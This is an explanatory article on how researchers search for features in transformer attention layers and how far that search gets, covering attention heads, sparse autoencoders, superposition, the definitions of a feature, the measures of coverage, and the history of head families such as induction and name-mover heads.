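# How complete is the search for features in attention layers?

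## What is an attention feature, and what would it mean to find them all?

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all of them use a design called the transformer, which alternates two kinds of layer. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) process each position separately, while attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs, have named a few dozen kinds of behaviour in attention layers, such as copying a name or continuing a phrase that occurred earlier. New searches tend to find the same kinds. The list may be nearly complete, or researchers may be finding only what they already know how to recognise. The field can't tell which without agreeing on what a search should count,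 and it has not yet done so.

### Inside an attention layer

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. A token's vector at any depth is therefore the sum of its starting value and everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

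An attention layer consists of attention heads that work in parallel, each on a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at token $i$. A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. The first turns the current token's vector into a "query", the second turns each candidate token's vector into a "key", and the dot product of query and key gives a score:

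$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions the head works in. A softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one over the current token and all earlier ones. These weights are the attention pattern $A$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The head's output at token $i$ is the weighted sum

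$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

and the layer's output is the sum of the outputs of its heads.

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in the attention pattern, and $W_O$ and $W_V$ only in what the head moves, so a head can be split into two circuits. The QK circuit determines which earlier tokens the head attends to. The OV circuit determines what information the head copies from an attended token and where in the residual stream it writes that information. Elhage and colleagues justify studying the two separately with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record the attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns held fixed. In the attention-only models they studied, the second run is linear.

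Induction is the standard example. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and, some lines later, "Harry" again, with each name being one token. The model can predict "Potter" using two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a head that always attends one token back copies information from "Harry" to "Potter", so the residual stream at "Potter" records that the preceding token was "Harry". In the later layer, an induction head forms a query from the second "Harry". This query matches the key at "Potter", which carries that record, so the head attends mostly to "Potter" and its OV circuit copies "Potter" forward as a prediction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) writes prev(X) for "the previous token was X" and say(X) for "predict X". In this notation, the QK circuit pairs X on the query side with prev(X) on the key side, and the OV circuit turns X into say(X). Elhage and colleagues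 checked the account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

The weights and the formulas above completely describe what an attention layer does. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV circuit written out token by token has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, in that each step is clear but the whole is too large for anyone to keep in mind. Researchers want a summary with a manageable number of parts, and they call each part an "attention feature".

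### Why a head is an uncertain unit

The head seems like the natural part to count because it is defined by the architecture, a model has a known number of them, and its attention pattern is easy to draw. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the early confidence in attention to this explicit map from token to token, which resembles the way people read. It also warns that these maps only show correlations until someone intervenes on the head, for instance by ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output and seeing what changes.

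Some heads, called polysemantic, do several unrelated things. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had described as measuring the width of the current line of text. On a broad sample of text, it did three things. It attended from a newline to the previous newline, which was the known behaviour; from the second half of a long word to the first, as from "ability" back to "interpret"; and from the second token of a year to the first, as from "776" back to "1" in 1776. The head's internal activations fell into a separate cluster for each behaviour, which is decent evidence that the distinction exists in the model and not only in the reader's interpretation. The year behaviour was also narrower than it looked. When the team varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly for 1000 to 1986 but not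 for later years, a limit that none of their other views had shown.

The same team's second case was a head known for picking the answer in multiple-choice questions. It was also active on dialogue and sentiment classification, with a different set of internal features each time. In every case they examined, the head attended to content already marked as relevant and copied it, so their tentative best guess is that this is one behaviour with many instances, despite its resemblance to polysemanticity. Activity in several settings therefore supports a count of three in one head and perhaps a count of one in another, and *HeadVis* gives no rule for telling which count applies.

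Work on neurons raises a second difficulty. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how a small network can represent more features than it has neurons. If each feature is active only rarely, the network can give the features overlapping directions and tolerate a little interference. As a result, a single neuron can have several meanings. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that something similar happens in heads, with one attention feature spread over several heads and each head carrying parts of several features. A polysemantic head does not prove this hypothesis, because heads have more room than neurons to keep behaviours separate. Other neurons have to resolve a neuron's ambiguity because it writes along a single direction, whereas a head writes into many dimensions and, as Luger and colleagues point out, can put unrelated behaviours in different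 directions without help from other heads.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan made the first attempt to demonstrate superposition in attention heads. They trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams were over-represented. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if token A occurred earlier and the current token is B, predict C". They chose rules with a common first token, such as 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5. One head cannot implement both, because once it attends to 0, its OV circuit writes the same output whether the current token is 1 or 2. When there were more such rules than heads, the trained models spread each rule over at least two heads, which the team mistook for superposition.

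Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reported that two heads can implement a large number of these rules without error. One head attends from the current token to itself and writes the matching prediction (4 for a 1, 5 for a 2). The other attends to 0 if there is one, and writes nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's prediction. Together they compute "if 0 has occurred, predict; otherwise don't". The team was no longer certain that superposition was the right description. A critic on the forum page of *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* went further, arguing that the researchers had assumed skip-trigrams were the model's own units, and that a rule that looks spread across heads may just be an algorithm nobody has understood yet. A count of attention features could go wrong in the same way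 if it assumes the wrong units.

In a later, cleaner toy model from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn, Olah and Conerly built five artificial attention features, each defined as a head with its own sparse pattern and sparse OV circuit. They then trained a model with only two heads to reproduce the features' combined effect. The five features formed a regular geometry, much like that of features that share too few neurons. This shows that attention superposition can happen when each feature is defined as a head, but it gives little evidence about whether it happens in language models.

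The evidence from language models is indirect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer model, in which each learned feature could use any mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The more flexible substitute would fit somewhat better whether or not the original model spread features across heads, but the single-head features were also harder to interpret and more often connected tokens with no apparent relation. The team said these results moderately increased their confidence in superposition. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that about a quarter of their learned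 units were spread over more than one head. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces and found that the attention pieces typically spanned several heads.

However, Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that "we have no confirmed example in a real LLM". Their standard is strict, requiring a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when a few heads are examined together. A learned unit that draws on two heads does not necessarily meet this standard, since both heads may be doing the same interpretable thing. For example, He and colleagues report an induction unit for the word "you" that is divided almost equally between two ordinary induction heads.

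### What a sparse autoencoder does

If heads are doubtful units, one option is to learn better ones from data. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set. Let $x$ now stand for the output of an attention layer at one token. The SAE computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{k=1}^{n} f_k(x)\, d_k$$

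Each $d_k$ is a direction in the layer's output, and $f_k(x)$ is the strength with which it is present. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so most strengths can be exactly zero. The full set of $n$ directions is the dictionary, and $n$ is usually much larger than the number of dimensions of $x$. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k(x)$$

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions at once. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is an unexplained remainder, and in practice it is never zero.

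Nobody specifies in advance that an SAE should find induction or names, so it suits a search that should not depend on expectations. But a person chooses $n$ and $\lambda$, which affect how many features it finds. If $n$ is too small, distinct features get lumped together, and if it is too large, a single feature may split into many narrow ones. In the May 2023 update, Anthropic's researchers hoped to find the right number by choosing the dictionary that, together with its activations, takes the least information to describe. This method found the correct number on synthetic data with a known number of factors. In January 2024, the team reported that they had applied dictionaries to small networks that classify handwritten digits and looked for a bend in the error curve that would mark the right size, but found none. They said their newer work on language models had the same problem. The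 features were interpretable, but nothing clearly showed that they were the true ones or that the search had found all of them.

### Rival definitions of an attention feature

One way to define an attention feature is as a direction that an SAE finds in the output of an attention layer. This definition is convenient because training needs only one token's activations at a time, and a feature that several heads compute together still appears as a single direction. However, it describes the result of attention, not the movement of information between tokens. Jermyn and colleagues note that such a feature has no fixed assignment to heads and cannot explain why the model attended where it did.

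On another view, an attention feature is a small head, with one rule for where to attend and another for what to move. Luger et al. expect the true features to look roughly like this, and they suspect the line-width head would split into three of them. He et al. used the same idea to build a layer of thousands of small heads, trained to reproduce the output of the original heads. Each small head writes along a single direction. They say "attention unit" instead of "feature" so that readers do not confuse a movement of information with a direction in the residual stream.

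The number of features in an attention layer can change by orders of magnitude depending on the definition. Each attention layer in Pythia-160M, a small open model, has 12 heads, while the substitute that He and colleagues trained for each layer has about 6,000 units. Their examples, which come from several layers, include separate units for induction on last names, abbreviations, the fragment "ve" and Italian. A researcher counting behaviours would count all of these as one, induction. Luger and colleagues make a similar complaint about every method whose units write along one direction. They say such methods split a behaviour that moves many kinds of information into many features, although it might be better understood as one.

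The third approach starts from the attention score and takes the feature to be a pairing. Anthropic's May 2023 update had already used "attentional feature" for a relationship between a pair of tokens. Newer work relates features at the two tokens. Suppose an SAE has decomposed the residual stream, so that feature $a$ is present at the attending token with strength $z_a$ and feature $b$ at the attended token with strength $z'_b$. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows that, up to an approximation about normalisation, a head's score is then a sum over pairs:

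$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{a}\sum_{b} z_a\, z'_b\, (q_a \cdot k_b) \;+\; \text{bias terms}$$

Here $q_a$ is the direction of feature $a$ after $W_Q$, and $k_b$ is the direction of feature $b$ after $W_K$. Each product is one reason for attending. In *HeadVis*, a head that does induction on rhyme attends from "gleam" in one line of a poem to the line break after "dream". The decomposition explains this by a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, paired with a feature for a newline after an "ee" sound. Defining features as pairs answers the question that output directions leave open, but it produces enormous lists. The dictionary behind that example has ten million features, which makes a hundred trillion possible pairs for each head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) uses coarser shared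 subspaces of a few dimensions, in which a category of meaning on the query side lines up with the same category on the key side.

Other proposals do not fit within any one of these three. Bushnaq and colleagues define their pieces as simple (rank-one) parts of weight matrices rather than as parts of the activations. A piece of the query matrix and a piece of the key matrix can act together, for example to detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) keeps the head but splits its weight matrices into singular vectors, the principal directions along which they read and write. It labels the vectors separately, on the ground that earlier methods gave each head one name and so missed heads with several functions.

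None of these has become the standard. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers wrote of features in general that "we don't really know what a 'feature' is". Three years later, Luger and colleagues say that nobody yet knows what attentional features look like in general, and they study heads as a stand-in. For now, a count of attention features means little without the method that produced it.

### What coverage means

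Coverage is the share of an attention layer that a search has found. To turn that into a number, one has to fix a unit, a set of texts and a weight. Let $U$ be all the units of the chosen kind in the layer, $F$ the ones the search has found, and $w_D(u)$ the weight of unit $u$ measured on texts $D$. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{u \in F} w_D(u)}{\sum_{u \in U} w_D(u)}$$

The unit can be a head, a feature under one of the definitions above, a behaviour, or a feature family (a group of features that a researcher judges to be of one kind). "Found" also needs a criterion, because a dictionary may contain a direction that no one has inspected, and most people would not call that a discovery.

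A search can only find features that become active on the texts it uses. Those texts might be prompts written for a single task or a broad sample of ordinary text, called the full distribution. The line-width head seemed specialized when tested on single-task prompts, but it performed three functions on the full distribution.

The weight can be the same for every unit, which gives a plain count. It can be frequency, so that a unit active on every tenth token counts for more than one active on every millionth. It can be the effect on loss, meaning how much the model's average error in predicting the next token rises when one ablates the unit. Or it can be importance for some purpose, which a person has to assign. Effect on loss has a practical advantage because ablating the whole layer gives a total without anyone having to list the units still missing. The loss-recovered score is based on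 this idea. There is no similar way to get a total count of features or families. However, effects on loss do not simply add up. Elhage and colleagues note that a head can have no weight on a connection because another head already performs the same function. For the same reason, ablating one of two redundant heads may change little while ablating both changes a lot.

A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a layer has 1,000 features in 40 families, and assume for simplicity that the features' effects on loss add up.

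| Family | Features | Activations per 1,000 tokens | Rise in loss if ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 600 | 900 | 0.30 |
| Previous token | 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Name copying | 50 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 37 other families, together | 250 | 500 | 0.05 |
| Whole layer | 1,000 | 2,500 | 0.50 |

A search finds every feature in the first three families and nothing else. Its coverage is 90 per cent by effect on loss (0.45 of 0.50), 80 per cent by frequency, 75 per cent by number of features and 7.5 per cent by number of families (3 of 40). All four figures are correct, but readers would judge the search very differently if a paper reported only the first rather than only the last.

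The other choices also change the result. If the 37 unknown families, which might include bracket matching and indentation, account for half of the layer's effect on loss on program code, the same search scores 50 per cent by that measure, even though the layer itself has not changed. If someone is checking the model for one particular behaviour, perhaps carrying an instruction from the start of a long conversation to its end, and that behaviour belongs to one of the 37, coverage for their purpose is zero. And if a second researcher sorts the unknown features into 7 broad families instead of 37, coverage by family rises from 7.5 to 30 per cent, although no one has found any new features. There may be no natural boundaries between families. When Jermyn and colleagues grouped their learned features by the heads they drew on, the group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no gap between large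 and small groups, however many groups they asked for.

An actual experiment produced a skew as steep as the invented one. In another part of *Progress on Attention*, the team tried to reproduce attention patterns from matched pairs of query and key features, each feature being a single direction. In almost every variant, roughly 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction's accuracy, however many features the team allowed. The team suspected that features of this simple form cannot reproduce attention patterns faithfully in any reasonable number, rather than that the heads do little besides induction. If so, the method could not express whatever else those heads do, and a bigger dictionary of the same kind would not have found it.

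## How were the familiar kinds of attention feature found?

Researchers built most of the current catalogue of attention features by studying whole attention heads, usually in one of two ways. Some guessed a pattern, wrote a score for it and ranked every head in a model by that score. Others chose a task and kept the heads that changed the model's answer when replaced. The two methods miss different things, and the catalogue has gaps from both.

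### The heads of 2019

The oldest entries come from models that read a whole sentence at once instead of predicting text from left to right. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues studied models that translate English into Russian, German and French. The encoder, the part of each model that reads the English sentence, had 48 attention heads. The team estimated how much each head contributed to the model's top prediction, then examined attention patterns, mainly in the highest-ranked heads. They saw three roles: positional heads attend to a neighbouring token, syntactic heads attend to a word in a particular grammatical relation (from a verb to its object, for instance), and one head in the first layer attends to the rarest tokens in the sentence.

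They then wrote a criterion for each role. A head counted as positional if its strongest attention fell on the same relative position at least 90 per cent of the time. For syntax, they used a parser to label four grammatical relations and checked how often each head's strongest attention linked two words in that relation. A head counted as syntactic if it did at least 10 per cent better than a rule that always picks the most common relative position. In one English–Russian model, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the rule. The best head for finding a noun's adjective was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the rule, so it may have been doing little more than attending to the adjacent word. They tested only four relations, so they would not have labelled a head that tracked a fifth, such as possession.

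The team found the rare-word head differently, by ranking heads by importance before looking for patterns. It ranked far above the others in its layer even though its attention was spread thinly, and the team then had to work out why. This approach can reveal roles that nobody has guessed.

Voita and colleagues removed heads from the encoder step by step while continuing to train it. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 0.15 points. Heads with positional and syntactic roles lasted longest. This suggests that the heads with no identified role mattered little for translation, though the extra training may have let the remaining heads take over some of their functions.

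In the same year, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined BERT, another model that reads in both directions. It reported heads that attend to punctuation-like delimiters, to tokens at a fixed offset, or broadly across the sentence. Other heads linked verbs to their direct objects, nouns to their determiners, and different mentions of the same person or thing. Some of these patterns cannot occur in today's language models, where a head cannot attend to the next token.

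### Ranking heads by a score

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in a small two-layer model by measuring how strongly its second-layer heads read from each first-layer head. Only one first-layer head had much influence, and the second-layer heads that read from it turned out to be doing induction. A year later, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) conceded that the original definition had been vague. They had given a name to a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. To look for the same heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters, where reading the weights is much harder, they needed a test based on behaviour alone.

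Their main test, the prefix-matching score, works like this:

1. Draw 25 tokens at random, leaving out the most and least common ones.
2. Repeat the block four times, with a marker for the start of the text in front.
3. Run the model and record every head's attention pattern.
4. Each time a token recurs, look up how much attention the head pays to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences.
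5. Average these values, repeat the procedure on ten random sequences, and rank the heads.

In the simplest case a block of $P$ different tokens appears twice. The earlier copy of token $i$ is then at position $i-P$, the token after that copy is at $i-P+1$, and the score of a head with attention pattern $A$ is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=P+1}^{2P} A_{i,\;i-P+1}$$

In the sequence "lamp seven river lamp seven river", an ideal induction head at the second "lamp" puts all its attention on the first "seven". It scores 1 if it does the equivalent at every later token. Olsson and colleagues also required a head to raise the predicted probability of the token it attends to, which they measured with a separate copying score from −1 to 1.

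When the tokens are random, as in the earlier test by Elhage and colleagues, only repetition makes "seven" likely. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives the same reason for using random tokens.

The test spread because it takes little compute, requires no knowledge of the weights and works on almost any transformer. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) applied a version of it to Meta's Llama-3-8B. Some heads scored as high as 0.98, and about 3 per cent scored 0.3 or more. The scores form a continuum, so the number of "induction heads" in a model depends on the threshold a researcher chooses. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) used the score on SpiritLM, a model that handles both speech and text, and found a similar distribution of high-scoring heads whether the random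 tokens were text, speech or a mixture.

But a ranking can only find heads that fit the pattern its score measures. A head that attends from the second "lamp" to the first "lamp", rather than to the token after the first "lamp", would score close to zero even though the same test sequence activates it. Researchers found heads of this kind by studying a task. The induction score also misses fuzzy induction, in which a head matches a rhyme or a translation instead of the same token.

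High scores also need careful interpretation. The 2024 study of Llama-3-8B used prefix matching alone, arguing that it picks out induction heads specifically. But Olsson and colleagues had found that models with more than 16 layers contain a few heads that match prefixes well but lower the probability of the token they attend to. These are not induction heads by their definition, yet a ranking by prefix matching would include them. A high score also doesn't describe everything a head does. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) notes that in practice the random-token definition also includes heads with more complex behaviours. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research said his group had replaced an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with a simple exact-match rule. The rule recovered about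 65 per cent of the loss caused by ablating the head. Allowing for matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10 per cent, which left about a quarter unexplained in a very small model.

Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 ablations, which revealed a head they could not identify with any of their scores. It formed in the second half of training in a six-layer model without MLP layers. It was not an induction head, but ablating it had an effect similar to undoing the early stage of training in which induction heads form. They list it among their unexplained curiosities.

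### Tracing a task backwards

The other main method requires a task but no guess about what a head attends to. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose a task they called indirect object identification, in which the model has to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". They used GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. It scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates. These scores are logits, the raw values a model gives candidate tokens before converting them to probabilities. The team measured the gap between the two names as the logit difference, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average.

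For each sentence, the team generated a second one from the same template with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. They then ran the model on the original sentence but swapped in one head's output from the second. If the logit difference fell, the head had been supplying information that the second sentence lacked. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains the two common forms of this experiment. In activation patching, researchers replace a head's whole output. In path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, they replace only what the head sends along one route, for example to one particular later head. Path patching shows which heads depend on which others.

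The search began at the model's output and worked backwards.

- **Which heads affect the answer directly?** Swapping heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer first, then head) sharply reduced the logit difference. These heads attended mostly to "Mary". When the team passed names through their OV circuits, the same name came out among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. They named them name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 did the reverse and lowered the probability of the name they attended to, so they became negative name movers.
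- **What steers the name movers towards "Mary"?** Patching their queries led to four heads that attend to the second "John" and make the name movers avoid the first. The team called these S-inhibition heads, S being the subject of the sentence.
- **How do those heads know that "John" is a repeat?** Patching their values led to duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and to induction heads, which attend to the token after the first "John" and rely on previous-token heads to find it.

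The team found the last class unexpectedly. They knocked out all the name movers at once to check for copies they might have missed, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had taken over. The team selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. These heads do not normally move the name to the output, so the team would probably have missed them if they had only swapped heads one at a time in an undamaged model.

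The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. With every other head held at its average output on the twin sentences, it kept 87 per cent of the logit difference. Wang and colleagues then tested whether it was complete. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, $F$ the average logit difference and $K$ a set of heads from the circuit. If the circuit contains everything relevant, removing $K$ should do the same damage to both, so

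$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

should be small for every choice of $K$. It was small when they picked $K$ at random or removed a whole class. When they searched for the worst case, adding heads to $K$ one at a time, the gap reached 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The sets that produced such gaps mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious meaning. The account was therefore incomplete even for the sentences it was built on.

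The search also reveals little about what the test sentences leave out. Patching detects only differences between a sentence and its twin, so the researchers' choice of twin determines which heads they can find. Both sentences come from the same template and call for a name at the end, so a head that only signals "a name comes next" would do the same in each. Swapping its output would change nothing, and the search would miss it.

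When the team added a second mention of Mary to the template prompts, in a sentence of its own, the model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23 per cent of cases, up from under 1 per cent. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". This behaviour could not have appeared with the original prompts, which mentioned her only once.

The circuit also showed that induction heads can do something other than predict the next token, which was their role in the original account. In this circuit, they pass the position of the first "John" to later heads.

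Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because a simple algorithm solves it: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other. Few things a language model does can be described so simply. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to the task, again in GPT-2 Small, partly because the findings could be compared with the existing literature.

### Additions since 2023

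Later families came from variations on these methods. Gould and colleagues (2023) scored the OV circuit by putting in a token such as "Monday" and checking whether "Tuesday" was the top output. They did the same for other ordered series, such as months and numbers, and called the heads that pass this test successor heads. McDougall and colleagues (2023) studied one of the negative name movers, head 10.7, on ordinary text. When earlier layers already predict a token that has appeared in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its probability. This behavior, which they named copy suppression, accounts for most of what the head does.

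Todd and colleagues (2023) used prompts that teach a task by example, such as pairs of opposites. They averaged each head's output over these prompts, inserted the average into a run with scrambled examples, and selected the heads that did most to restore the right answer. They are called function-vector heads, and researchers dispute whether they or induction heads matter more for learning from examples. Wu and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long document, asked the model about it, and scored each head by how often it attended to the exact token the model was copying into its answer. The heads with high scores are called retrieval heads. Tan and colleagues applied the idea in 2026 to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. In any one layer, only a few heads contributed much to the answer on a long-document retrieval task, so the team kept full attention for those heads and used a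 more efficient form for the rest.

Many names now come straight from a task or a benchmark. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, cite work from 2024 and 2025 on heads for arithmetic, safety, syllogisms and hallucination under false premises. Their own study adds heads for mathematics, code, swearing and rhyme in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They avoid testing heads one at a time by knocking out many random sets of heads and recording the model's accuracy $y_i$ in each run $i$. They then fit

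$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\beta_0$ is the baseline accuracy, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if run $i$ lacks head $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $x_j$ is the effect of losing that head. The fit favours solutions in which most $x_j$ are zero, and the most negative values mark the heads that matter. The method needs up to 50 times fewer runs than testing each head, and removing as few as five of the heads it picks can cut performance on the target task by up to 60 per cent.

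The drawback is that the model treats the effects of heads as additive and everything else as noise. Heads that can substitute for each other, like the name movers and their backups, violate the assumption of additivity. The method also identifies heads without explaining what they attend to or copy. Removing some of these heads hurts performance on many tasks. Bair and colleagues call them universal heads and suggest that they perform computations needed for language in general, but no task in the study separates these computations from one another.

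In one case study, Luger and colleagues started by listing the tokens that a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 most often attended from and to in ordinary text, without a score for the behaviour or a task to guide them. Most of the tokens were places. This gave them a clue, but they still had to guess a rule before they could test it. After trying a few sentences by hand, they wrote 185 that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city among them. In 98 per cent of these, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. They call this behaviour same-set suppression. The head's activity on ordinary text only partly fits it, and the team says it has isolated one piece of what the head does.

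| Family | Year | Route | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional, syntactic, rare-word | 2019 | Importance ranking, inspection, then a criterion for each | Translation encoders |
| Delimiter, grammatical relation, coreference | 2019 | Analysis of attention patterns | BERT |
| Induction | 2021–22 | Connections between heads, then a score | Small attention-only models, later up to 13 billion parameters |
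| Name mover, negative and backup name mover, S-inhibition, duplicate-token | 2022 | Task and patching | GPT-2 Small |
| Successor | 2023 | Score on the OV circuit | Several open models, including GPT-2 and Pythia |
| Copy suppression | 2023 | Closer study of a head found through a task | GPT-2 Small |
| Function-vector | 2023 | Tasks taught by example, and patching | GPT-J and other open models |
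| Retrieval | 2024 | Score computed on a task | Several open models, including Llama and Qwen |
| Line-width, answer-selection | 2025 | Task | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Mathematics, code, swearing, rhyme | 2026 | Task and random knockouts | Llama and Qwen |
| Same-set suppression | 2026 | Inspection on ordinary text, then test sentences | Claude Haiku 3.5 |

### What surveys can say about coverage

Surveys of head functions, such as the one by Zheng and colleagues (2024), sort published findings into a taxonomy. These surveys show which roles researchers have reported, but they can't show how complete the search is, because the papers they collect cover different heads in different models and give no total to compare against. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, review the same literature and find that most analyses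 rely on manual inspection or hand-made rules, which "may overlook novel or subtle behaviors". They built an automatic method to avoid this problem, but they drew on circuits that others had already described to choose the 11 tasks they applied it to. One of these tasks is a version of indirect object identification for program code.

Luger and colleagues name two gaps. Researchers have done less work on heads that often attend over long distances, which may matter for how a model follows an instruction given at the start of a conversation. The team has also studied only one pair of tokens at a time. A head can follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score than B, and nobody would see that rule by looking at A or B alone.

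## How do a researcher's expectations influence what is found?

Researchers searching for attention features pick a model and some texts, decide what to measure, look at a few examples, name the pattern and choose which results to pursue further. They cannot inspect everything, so each choice depends on some idea of what is worth finding, and the easiest source of such ideas is the list of earlier findings. The final catalogue can therefore lean towards familiar families of features even if every choice was reasonable.

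### Choosing the model, the texts and the tasks

Katzy and colleagues' automatic method starts with almost no assumptions. It treats attention patterns as images, hides half of each one and trains a network to fill in the missing part, which requires no labels. The team trained it on 72 million patterns from StarCoder2, a family of code models, recorded while the models filled randomly placed gaps in Java files. The team's expectations shaped its choice of 11 tasks, which it based on known circuits because Java offered too many possibilities to search. In nine of the tasks, the model has to fill in a variable name, one of three kinds of literal value, one of three kinds of operator, a closing bracket or a line ending. The other two are baselines with random gaps and random tokens. Katzy and colleagues acknowledge that targeting known behaviours may have hidden subtler ones, such as a difference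 between the first token of a variable name and the later tokens.

The researchers made other choices for practical reasons. They picked StarCoder2 because its developers disclose its training data, and Java because it is wordy. They trained the network only on patterns from correct predictions because they feared that training might otherwise fail. The network therefore had little chance to learn patterns that appear mainly when the model makes a mistake, although the researchers did include wrong predictions when they later grouped the patterns.

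Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, call their search "concept-agnostic". A user supplies a concept as a vector, and the method returns the heads whose outputs are closest to it in direction. This works for any concept, but someone has to think of the concept first. One set of experiments required SAE features with published interpretations, which excluded any feature that nobody had interpreted. The team knew of only one such set of features, so they used the model it was made for, Gemma-2-2B-IT, and tested "dog", "San Francisco", "yelling" and "French". The five heads for "French" were all in later layers, which the team took as confirmation of earlier work suggesting that multilingual models work in English and translate near the end.

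In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) decided in advance to look for eight functions inspired by cognitive science: retrieval, knowledge recall, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding, mathematical calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making. GPT-4o split questions from reasoning benchmarks into subquestions and assigned each one a function. Human annotators checked the results and kept 3,402 subquestions. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the function from the activity of the attention heads, and scored each head by its contribution to each prediction. Because the classifier has only eight outputs, a head that does something else will either score low or be assigned to the closest of the eight functions.

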